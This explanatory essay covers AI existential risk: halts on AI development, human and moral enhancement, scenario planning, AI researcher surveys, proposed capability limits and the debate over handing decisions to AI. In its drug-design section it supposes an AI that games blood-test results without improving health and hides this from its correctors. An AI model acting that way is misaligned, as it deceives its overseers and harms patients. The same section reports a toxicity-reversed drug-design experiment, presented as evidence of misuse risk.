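In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they don't think a halt could last forever, because they expect that researchers would eventually find much more efficient ways to build AI or that someone would get around the ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* discusses ways to locate existing AI chips and monitor them. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons has been in force since 1970, and only nine countries have them, so an imperfect agreement can do a lot of good for half a century. But enriching uranium still takes a large plant, whereas better algorithms could steadily reduce the number of chips a violator had to hide.

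*Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* (2026) defends genetic enhancement even without a halt, while conceding that it is almost useless if AI able to take over the world arrives within 15 years. Suppose that such AI has a constant chance h of arriving each year, and that its arrival is a catastrophe unless people have found a solution first. Finding the solution in year 40 instead of year 50 then reduces the total risk by

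(1 − h)^40 − (1 − h)^50.

The last column of the table adds a 30-year halt, during which the chance is zero. That leaves 10 dangerous years before the earlier solution and 20 before the later one.

| Yearly chance of dangerous AI | Risk avoided without a halt | Risk avoided after a 30-year halt |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 percentage points | 24 percentage points |
| 10% | 1 | 23 |
| 25% | 0.001 | 5 |

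For people who expect dangerous AI soon, a halt to AI development would raise the value of enhancement work from very little to a good deal. The figures depend on the solution working and on enhanced people not making dangerous AI more likely.

Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but the methods might take just as long to develop. Geneticists can learn from the many people who already carry different variants, but researchers who altered an adult's brain might wait a year for a single result, and practice at taking the tests could distort it. Animal experiments can show whether a treatment is safe but not whether it improves human reasoning. *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* therefore predicts decades of experiments, unless someone funds an effort the size of the Manhattan Project.

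AI could shorten the laboratory work, but not the time children take to grow up. If it cut ten years of research on eggs and stem cells to one, the first enhanced researchers would start work in 26 years instead of 35. It could save more time on whole brain emulation, which doesn't require that wait. Yudkowsky and Soares think that AI designed for biotechnology might help, but they doubt that even people much smarter than Einstein could solve alignment quickly during an arms race.

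Research on the brain could also speed up AI. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares worry that a half-understood account of how brains store knowledge might help AI developers before biologists could use it to help people. TsviBT similarly worries that a partly successful attempt at brain emulation could be a major advance in AI. A halt that allowed this research would need rules about who could see the results.

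### Merging and Chalmers's four futures

Yudkowsky and Soares compare merging with AI to trying to save horses from being replaced by cars by building cyborg horses. A cyborg horse as fast as a racing car may be possible in principle, but nobody could have built one in 1908, when Ford introduced the Model T. Even if a person could control ten computers by thought, an AI could control a million and work ten thousand times faster.

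The analogy is a little unfair, because a horse adds nothing to a car, whereas people still improve some of the work they do with AI. But their contribution will probably shrink as AI improves, and current implants transmit information more slowly than a good typist.

A defender of merging could reply that people do not need to match the machine's speed, because they could set the aims and leave the machine to achieve them, as a company's owner relies on its staff. But the machine would then have to pursue those aims faithfully, so merging would not avoid the alignment problem. A commenter on *Biological superintelligence* calls this the "Dr. Octopus" problem, after the Spider-Man villain whose AI-controlled mechanical arms take control of him.

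Chalmers suspects that enhancement that keeps a biological core would be "at best a first stage" in an intelligence explosion, because biological processing is slow and the brain's structure may limit what it can think. Beyond some point, people would have to replace the biological core, or wholly artificial systems would overtake them. These limits are a good reason to doubt that enhanced brains could win a race against machines, but they matter much less for Yudkowsky and Soares's plan, which needs researchers only one or two steps beyond the best minds so far.

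Chalmers describes four possible futures for people in a world with superintelligent machines:

- **Extinction.** The machines survive and people do not.
- **Isolation.** People have little or no contact with the machines, perhaps because one group or both live in virtual worlds. Chalmers thinks many would dislike being cut off from progress elsewhere.
- **Inferiority.** People share a world with machines that are far more capable. Chalmers doubts that this would work, because the machines would be so much faster, and thinks it would make human lives less significant. It might be more attractive if the machines valued human happiness above everything else.
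- **Integration.** People become superintelligent too, through enhancement or through uploading followed by enhancement.

Chalmers prefers integration, because people would then be the machines' peers. But if superintelligent machines came first, people could integrate only with their permission or help, so developers would already have had to solve most of the alignment problem. Isolation has the same weakness, since it would last only as long as the machines respected the boundary.

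People who enhance themselves could also have a different future from those who don't. Vinge hoped that those who chose to remain unaltered would receive benign treatment, perhaps even "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". They might be comfortable, but they would still depend on the goodwill of enhanced people.

### Abler researchers during a halt

Yudkowsky and Soares believe that the alignment problem has a solution, but that people are bad at telling whether they have found it. Alchemists, for example, sincerely thought they were learning to turn lead into gold. They could go on being wrong, whereas a mistake about superintelligence could kill everyone.

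Yudkowsky and Soares think asking AI to solve the problem is risky, because an AI that could solve what the best human researchers cannot would be capable enough to be dangerous, and those researchers could not reliably check its answer. Smarter people might be able to do the work themselves. Einstein worked out general relativity mainly by thinking hard about limited evidence, decades before satellite clocks confirmed its effects. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people slightly smarter than Einstein or von Neumann would notice their own biases and expect a plan to work only when it would.

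History gives only mixed support for this hope. Isaac Newton spent years on alchemy, and Einstein spent much of his last three decades on a unified theory of physics that did not succeed. The psychologist Keith Stanovich and his colleagues have found that more intelligent people are about as likely as others to judge evidence in a way that favours their own side. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that even Newton and Einstein were not intelligent enough, but we can't check this because nobody has met a person who is.

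Their plan also depends on what the enhanced people choose to do, since a child whose parents selected for intelligence might become a violinist instead of working on alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that it is very uncertain whether enhancement would work in practice, and they also want governments to explore other ways out of a halt. In *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, they add that enhanced people might help without solving alignment, by designing better treaties, professional rules and government policies, which would be useful even if they only prolonged the halt.

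### Whether abler people would lower the risk

In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), TsviBT argues more broadly that making people more intelligent would reduce existential risk from AI. One argument, based on Bostrom and Ord's reversal test, is that making people more intelligent would probably make them safer, since making them less intelligent would not.

The first step can be disputed. If everyone's IQ fell by 10 points, the share of people above 145 would fall to about one eleventh of its current level. Progress in AI would probably slow greatly and might stop short of superintelligence, so someone who considers AI by far the greatest danger could reasonably say that the change would make humanity safer. *HIA and X-risk part 2*, where TsviBT collects arguments on the other side, offers another answer to the test. On this view, laws and institutions have adapted to people's present abilities,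 so a rapid change in either direction could weaken society's control over dangerous technology.

TsviBT also argues that more capable people would have less reason to build superintelligent AI. If millions of human geniuses were already curing cancer and slowing ageing, fewer people would want to gamble on a machine that might do the same. People would also have more money and time to supervise AI research. These benefits could weaken the public case for taking a large risk, but AI companies also want profits, and software that works day and night would still be cheaper than hiring geniuses. *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* suggests the effect is probably not very large.

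TsviBT argues that good outcomes need more insight than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. Piling up nuclear material until it melts down is also easier than building a working power station. TsviBT infers that extra intelligence helps people achieve good outcomes more than bad ones, especially when they have only one chance to succeed.

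Suppose researchers need an IQ of at least 130 to help build dangerous AI and at least 160 to make it safe (both thresholds are invented). The table shows what would happen in a population of 100 million if everyone gained 15 points.

| | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| People above 130 | 2.3 million | 15.9 million | 7-fold |
| People above 160 | 3,200 | 135,000 | 43-fold |
| People above 130 for each person above 160 | About 720 | About 120 | |

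The balance improves, as TsviBT expects, but there are also 13.6 million more people who could help build something dangerous. Whether humanity is safer depends on whether the most able people can persuade or stop the rest. If one careless group can cause a catastrophe, the increase in numbers could matter more than the better balance.

*HIA and X-risk part 2* gives several reasons to expect human enhancement to bring dangerous AI sooner. AI developers can try many ideas in parallel and quickly see what works, while alignment researchers often need a deep understanding of the whole problem to make progress. Regulators depend more on patient explanation and negotiation than on brilliant ideas, so enhancement would speed up their work less. AI companies can also offer very able people high salaries.

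Speeding up AI development and alignment research equally might not help. If dangerous AI is 40 years away and a solution to alignment is 60 years away, doubling the speed of both brings them to 20 and 30 years. Dangerous AI still comes first, and it arrives 20 years earlier than it would have otherwise.

A halt would reduce this danger but not remove it, because inspectors who can find a large data centre can't easily find a theorist with an ordinary computer. Yudkowsky and Soares expect efficient algorithms to end the halt. Enhanced people might discover those algorithms and so leave themselves less time to work on alignment.

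A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* adds that millions of people already have IQs above 145, and hardly any of them are working to reduce the risk from AI. High intelligence may therefore do little to help people recognise which problems matter most. TsviBT replies that this is probably the most important open question about the approach, but still expects enhancement to be valuable. The point is fair but not decisive, because people also choose their work based on what employers will pay for and what their friends respect. Changing those incentives might get more help from the very able people society already has, without waiting 25 years.

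### Human motives and changing values

Enhanced people would start with human motives, which is their main advantage over machines. Chalmers expects people with enhanced brains, and emulations of people, to keep roughly the same basic values. They would also keep human faults, but people understand those faults fairly well. Chalmers therefore advises trying this route to superintelligence first, if possible. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise call people "pre-aligned" and think others have some chance of telling which very intelligent people are actually kind.

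Human motives are a limited safeguard, since every dictator had them. The deadly competitiveness that worried Vinge persists even in modern society, where losers can copy the winners' methods or join their enterprises. Ordinary human limits also do much to protect people from one another. A tyrant has to sleep, grows old and can't be in two places at once. Someone with a much better biological brain would still have these limits, but an emulation could run faster and make copies of itself.

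Values could also change during enhancement. TsviBT considers this risk greatest for emulation, partly because the deeper parts of the brain strongly influence what people value and would be harder to model than the cortex, since their cells are more varied. If engineers filled in the missing details with whatever made the emulation work, they might create a person with the same memories but different values. Chalmers adds that even an accurate emulation might come to care more about other emulations than about biological people, because its circumstances had changed.

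The approaches most likely to preserve human values are therefore generally the slowest and weakest. A child from a selected embryo would be an ordinary person but could not compete with a superintelligent machine. An emulation might compete, but engineers would have to check its values much more carefully. *Biological superintelligence* also includes coarse simulations of a brain's general design, which blurs this difference. Such a system would not copy any particular person, so there would be little reason to assume it had human values.

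Yudkowsky and Soares say people could reasonably fear that enhanced researchers might seize power. They suggest choosing people who are already visibly altruistic, raising their intelligence slowly and placing them in an institution with good incentives. This might work for adults who volunteered. It would be much harder with embryos, because nobody can observe a person's character before birth, and the institution would have to decide what to do with children who turned out to be clever and selfish.

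### Elites and unequal access

Whether enhancement would create the "rather sinister elite" that Vinge's reviewer feared depends on the size of the gains. Suppose only 1% of children in a generation receive an enhancement.

| Gain | Share of people above IQ 145 who are enhanced |
|---|---|
| 7 points | About 4% |
| 50 points | About 82% |

Embryo selection as companies now offer it would give wealthy families a small advantage, probably smaller than the one they already get from good schools and connections. A gain of 50 IQ points would let a tiny minority dominate science, business and government within a generation. Their children could start with the same enhancement and more money, so the gap might keep growing. A country that refused to share the method would also give its rivals a reason to speed up their own work on enhancement or AI.

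Wide access would make such an elite less likely. Clinics already provide IVF on a large scale, and governments could pay for genetic enhancement as some now pay for fertility treatment. TsviBT argues that if everyone could become more capable, the majority could better restrain the few who act dangerously. This is plausible if the majority opposes dangerous AI and has the political power to stop it.

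Limiting enhancement to a small, carefully chosen team would make the enhanced people easier to watch, but they could become the elite that Vinge's reviewer feared. Enhancing everyone would spread power more evenly, but it would also give many more people the ability to build dangerous technology. TsviBT assumes open access, partly because reserving enhancement for people judged to be good would probably be impossible and would cause serious conflict.

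### Moral enhancement

Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, start from the same premise as TsviBT, that causing harm is easier than doing good, but reach a much more worrying conclusion. They argue that science already lets people wipe out life on Earth, and that cognitive enhancement would increase this danger by speeding up technological progress. They think traditional moral education is probably not enough to prevent disaster, so they want researchers to look for biological ways to make people more moral.

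If 1,000 people could each build a weapon able to destroy humanity, and each had a 1-in-100,000 chance of using it in a given year, the total risk would be about 1% a year. If cognitive enhancement raised the number of such people to 100,000, the risk would be about 63% a year. To bring it back to 1%, moral enhancement would have to make each of them a hundred times less likely to use the weapon.

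The treatment would also have to reach nearly everyone. If 1% of the 100,000 refused it, and they were ten times as dangerous as average, the yearly risk would still be about 10%. The people most likely to cause a disaster would probably be among the least willing to accept treatment, so Persson and Savulescu's argument seems to lead towards making it compulsory.

In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, the philosopher John Harris objects strongly to Persson and Savulescu's position, which he reads as a call to delay cognitive enhancement until moral enhancement is perfect, available everywhere and compulsory. Harris thinks that moral enhancement must consist largely of cognitive enhancement, because people need to understand the effects of their actions in order to act well. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, reports that he also considers cognitive enhancement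 the best defence against disaster, since intelligent people can design vaccines as well as viruses.

Persson and Savulescu deny that cognitive enhancement is enough. *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement* summarises their view that human psychology is poorly suited to the modern world, because people care far more about the near future and those close to them than about distant strangers. More knowledge does not always change this. Many people know that a small donation could save a child's life in another country but do not give. But Harris is right that better understanding sometimes improves behaviour, as when people abandon a prejudice after learning that it rests on a false belief.

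The objection that moral enhancement reduces freedom is strongest against compulsory treatment. Kind people are no less free for finding cruelty unappealing, so a drug that made volunteers kinder would not obviously reduce their freedom. A government that forced the drug on everyone would reduce people's freedom, and could define morality as obedience. Such a programme might also make it easier for a few people to seize power.

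For now the dispute is mostly theoretical, because nobody has a reliable moral enhancer. The hormone oxytocin once seemed promising because it appeared to increase trust. Carsten De Dreu and colleagues (2011) gave it to Dutch men and found that it made them favour their own group, a tendency that Persson and Savulescu want to weaken. Kindness and wisdom are also harder to measure than IQ, so they are harder to select for in embryos.

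*Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* proposes relying partly on chance, because if enough people became highly intelligent, some would also happen to be wise, persistent and sane. If one in 1,000 had all the qualities that alignment research needs, a million enhanced people would include 1,000 suitable researchers. But the million would also include some highly intelligent people who were cruel, growing up at the same time as the researchers.

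## Why both outcomes need to be imagined

AI, like human enhancement, could do great good or great harm. Shanahan responds in *The Technological Singularity* (2015) by exploring a range of scenarios without predicting which will happen. According to Penguin Random House's summary of the book, where the phrase "existential opportunity" appears, people need to imagine both the threat and the opportunity to bring about the better outcome.

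### Shanahan's argument

According to Wyatt's (2020) review of *The Technological Singularity*, Shanahan thought it was a mistake to suggest that human-level AI is just around the corner, and also a mistake to suppose that it will never come. The second mistake now looks much worse. In 2015 Shanahan told Imperial College London, where he was a professor, that nobody knew whether such an AI would be human-like or alien, but that people could make educated guesses and prepare.

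Shanahan's hopes and fears both arise because designers could choose what an AI wants. An AI that never ate or slept and wanted only to work could speed up research on cancer, dementia and climate change. It could also cause havoc in pursuit of its reward. Designers might attach an enormous penalty to any action that broke a moral rule, but Shanahan thought this surprisingly difficult to do. Von Neumann made a similar point about all technology in 1955, when he said it is "never possible to separate the lions from the lambs" (quoted in Nielsen, 2024, *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*).

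A reasonable reconstruction of the argument for imagining both outcomes has three steps:

1. What people do beforehand affects which outcome they get.
2. Someone who pictures only disaster will overlook what a ban would cost and will have nothing to aim for beyond survival. Someone who pictures only success will overlook the conditions it depends on.
3. Comparing the two pictures shows where they diverge, and therefore which choices matter most.

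The first step would fail if competition made AI development impossible to steer. Vinge came close to this view, but even he thought people could influence how the process began.

### A drug-designing AI with two endings

Suppose a company builds an AI that designs medicines for the diseases of old age and orders the compounds from an automated laboratory. In one future, the AI finds drugs that slow Alzheimer's disease and heart failure. Independent laboratories repeat the results, regulators approve the drugs, and health services can afford them. In another, someone with access asks the AI for a poison. In a third, nobody misuses the AI, but it learns to improve patients' blood test results without improving their health, and conceals this from the people who could correct it.

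The poison is plausible. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported changing a drug-design program to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers made none of them, and making such a molecule is much harder than designing it on a computer.

A few choices separate the two futures:

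| Choice | Towards the better ending | Towards the worse ending |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as success for the AI | Patients' health over several years | A quick blood test |
| Who can give it instructions | Known researchers, with a record of every request | Anyone who pays |
| Who approves laboratory orders | A chemist | The AI |
| Who checks the results | Independent laboratories | The company alone |

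Someone who thought only about the nerve agent might ban the program. If its drugs would have prevented 100,000 deaths a year, a ten-year ban would result in a million deaths. Thinking only about the cures might lead someone to let anyone download the program, which nobody could later undo. A person who considered both would be more likely to keep the program but restrict access and check the compounds it orders. If it ordered 1,000 a day and each took ten minutes to check, 21 chemists could do the work.

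This safeguard depends on the chemists understanding what they approve. An AI far more capable than they are could order a compound whose purpose they don't recognise, so they would need a different safeguard before AI becomes that capable.

### Whether anyone can foresee the far side

If Vinge is right that nobody can foresee what greater minds will do, imagining either outcome may be of little use. Nielsen argues more sharply that if people can already describe a route to catastrophe in detail, finding it doesn't require superhuman intelligence. The dangers peculiar to a superintelligence are therefore likely to be missing from every scenario people write.

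Nielsen's example is Admiral William Leahy, the chief of staff of the US armed forces at the end of the Second World War. Speaking as an expert in explosives, Leahy said that the atomic bomb would never go off. He had taught physics and chemistry, and Nielsen does not think he lacked imagination. Anyone who did not know a good deal of recent physics would have found it absurd that two pieces of metal could destroy a city.

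Vinge and Nielsen are right about the details, but people make most of the choices in the table before anything superhuman exists. A company can decide who may instruct its AI without knowing what the AI will discover. Foresight matters more for rules meant to last. Von Neumann thought most first guesses about the effects of new technology were wrong and put his hope in a long series of small, correct decisions. On that view, people should revise their scenarios often and be wary of choices they cannot reverse.

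Nielsen also points out that a convincing enough warning would lead people to prevent the disaster. A scenario that never comes true may have helped prevent the disaster it described, so it would be unfair to judge scenarios only by how many came true. But this also makes it hard to tell a successful warning from a false alarm.

### Whether vivid stories mislead

Imagining an event can make it seem more likely. The psychologist John Carroll (1978) asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the 1976 US presidential election. Each group gave the candidate they had imagined winning a better chance than the other group did.

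Added detail can make a story more convincing while making it less probable. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. A second group estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The second scenario cannot be more likely than the first, because it is one way for the first to happen. Yet the average estimates were 0.14% for the first and 0.47% for the second.

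Imagining an alternative partly corrects the bias towards a single imagined outcome. Edward Hirt and Keith Markman (1995) found that people who had explained one outcome were less biased towards it if they then explained another plausible outcome. But the political scientist Philip Tetlock (2005) found that when experts worked through many scenarios, they raised the probability of each until the total was well over 100%. Someone who pictures both extinction and the end of ageing may likewise overestimate both, and underestimate less dramatic futures in which AI helps some people and harms others.

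It is therefore safer to use scenarios to find causes and choices than to estimate probabilities. Any probability estimates should include the dull outcomes and add up to 100%.

Some people also consider hypothetical dangers from superintelligence a distraction from ethical problems AI already causes, as the University of Oxford notes. But the artist and scholar Dejan Grba (2025) observes that speculation about AI already influences research, business and politics. If careful writers stopped speculating, most of the remaining speculation would come from films and company announcements.

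### Fuller's complaint about precaution

The sociologist Steve Fuller, by contrast, complains in an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that Bostrom treats existential risk as a threat rather than an opportunity. Fuller calls this attitude "precautionary" because it concentrates on preventing the worst. He prefers a "proactionary" attitude, which looks for what a great upheaval would make possible.

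Fuller's model is Herman Kahn, a RAND Corporation analyst who worked out how society might continue after a nuclear war. Fuller credits Kahn's projections with helping to justify reforms in the 1960s, such as environments that suit disabled people. People kept the benefits of these reforms even though the war never came. Fuller therefore recommends imagining that some catastrophes have already happened and redesigning the world so that people could carry on.

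This is good advice for preparations that are useful anyway. Cleaner indoor air, for example, would slow a pandemic and also prevent ordinary colds. But the advice assumes there will be survivors. Fuller thinks a disaster that kills a large part of humanity is much more likely than one that kills everyone. That is plausible for climate change, his own example, but he gives little reason to believe it of a hostile superintelligence beyond his confidence in human adaptability. The peaceful end of the Cold War is weak evidence too, since a few different decisions during the Cuban missile crisis might have led to nuclear war.

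The complaint also fits Bostrom less well now that he has calculated how many years of life people could lose to a delay. Fuller is more persuasive about what psychologists call adaptive preference formation, in which people come to want the world they think most likely because this makes them feel secure. He adds that those who die in the transition, or whose values formed before it, might not agree that the change was good. If he is right, someone who imagines only one future may stop looking for ways to avoid it.

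### What AI researchers expect

Many AI researchers already take both extremes seriously. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Respondents had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then rated the overall impact on humanity "in the long run" by dividing 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

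Among the 2,704 who answered this question, the median probability was 10% for an extremely good outcome and 5% for an extremely bad one, and 64% gave both outcomes some chance. Of those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% gave at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome. Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least 5% to an extremely good one.

| Year of survey | Researchers taking part | Median for extremely good | Median for extremely bad |
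|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 20% | 5% |
| 2019 | 524 | 20% | 2% |
| 2022 | 738 | 10% | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 10% | 5% |

Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports an older survey, in which 170 experts answered a similar question in 2012 and 2013. Their average answers were 24% for an extremely good outcome and 18% for an extremely bad one, compared with an average of 9% for extremely bad in 2023. Averages tend to be higher than medians here because a few people give very large figures.

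None of these numbers measures the danger, and small changes in wording can change the answers a lot. In 2023, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047, but when asked about every occupation, they gave the same chance by 2116. Researchers asked directly about extinction or permanent disempowerment gave an average probability of 16%, while the median was still 5%.

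Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a broader objection from Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He was one of about 20,000 people invited to take the survey, and he declined because he thought many questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". This criticism applies less to the question with five outcomes, which offers as many good outcomes as bad ones. But only about 14% of those invited took part. Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates, though people worried about AI could still have been more likely to respond.

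The answer also depends greatly on who gives it. In 2022, 88 superforecasters, people with excellent records in prediction contests, gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people surveyed before a talk at Harvard gave an average chance of 50.5% for extinction or severe disempowerment. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than most.

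The 2023 answers also predate most of what AI can do today. In July 2025, Grace replied to *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025) that results from a 2024 round "should be out soon", but they do not appear to have come out.

Giving weight to both outcomes does not settle what to do. The 2023 survey asked researchers which pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 39% a faster one. Podcast guests were more sharply divided than the survey respondents. Koçak and colleagues paired optimistic with pessimistic conclusions about existential risk and judged the two incompatible in 82% of the pairs. People who call the danger "manageable" or "unsolvable" have already chosen one outcome, but they could allow for both by stating a probability instead.

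### Limits on capability in late 2026

The leaders of AI companies now also invoke both outcomes. In their essay of 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman write that AI should give people more power and leave them in control of the future. OpenAI cites this belief as its reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits would loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

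To compare models, OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p),

where p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. If a model gave two words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity would be 4, the same as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. Lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's own figures. He acknowledged that this would help competitors see where OpenAI stood, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports.

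Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing his company's figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) agrees that AI must not improve itself without human oversight, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on this measure. The measure describes a model before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches it to write code and solve scientific problems, so it misses much of what makes the model capable. Companies could also game it easily, and a limit would push them to do more reinforcement learning instead.

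An estimate from the same week supports him. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that downloadable models with the same perplexity still improved 52% as fast as the best downloadable models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). A cap on perplexity might therefore halve the speed of progress at most, though Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' private models. Halving the speed would still give researchers about twice as long to develop safeguards, but patients would also wait longer for any cures.

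Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. The education writer Stephen Downes calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh, because the first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do, and a company could fail to meet that condition. But the essay describes the two futures much more clearly than the choices that would lead to one or the other.

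### Handing decisions to AI

A second dispute concerns what people should do if AI proves both safe and wiser than they are. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published on 25 November, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and often should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view argue that once self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, insisting on driving causes avoidable deaths, and that the same might be true of insisting on human control in medicine or disaster prevention. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, answered that people should not accept "a 'handover' of society to AI".

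Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, according to Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He opposes letting AI govern but thinks that having it do tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug is clearly desirable in many cases. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products, as Mills reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026). Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him, according to Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026).

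The distinction between tasks and government is useful but blurry. Designing a cancer drug is a task and deciding how much a country spends on cancer is government, but decisions such as which drugs to test first, which to approve and which patients should get them fall in between. An AI might make each of these decisions better than a committee, but a country that handed them over one at a time could end up with a health system that no person directed.

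When people hand a decision to AI, whether they can take it back may matter more than what kind of decision it is. If a health service let AI choose treatments and patients did worse, it could return the choice to doctors only if it still employed enough who had kept up their skills. Otherwise the handover would be permanent, even if nobody had intended that.
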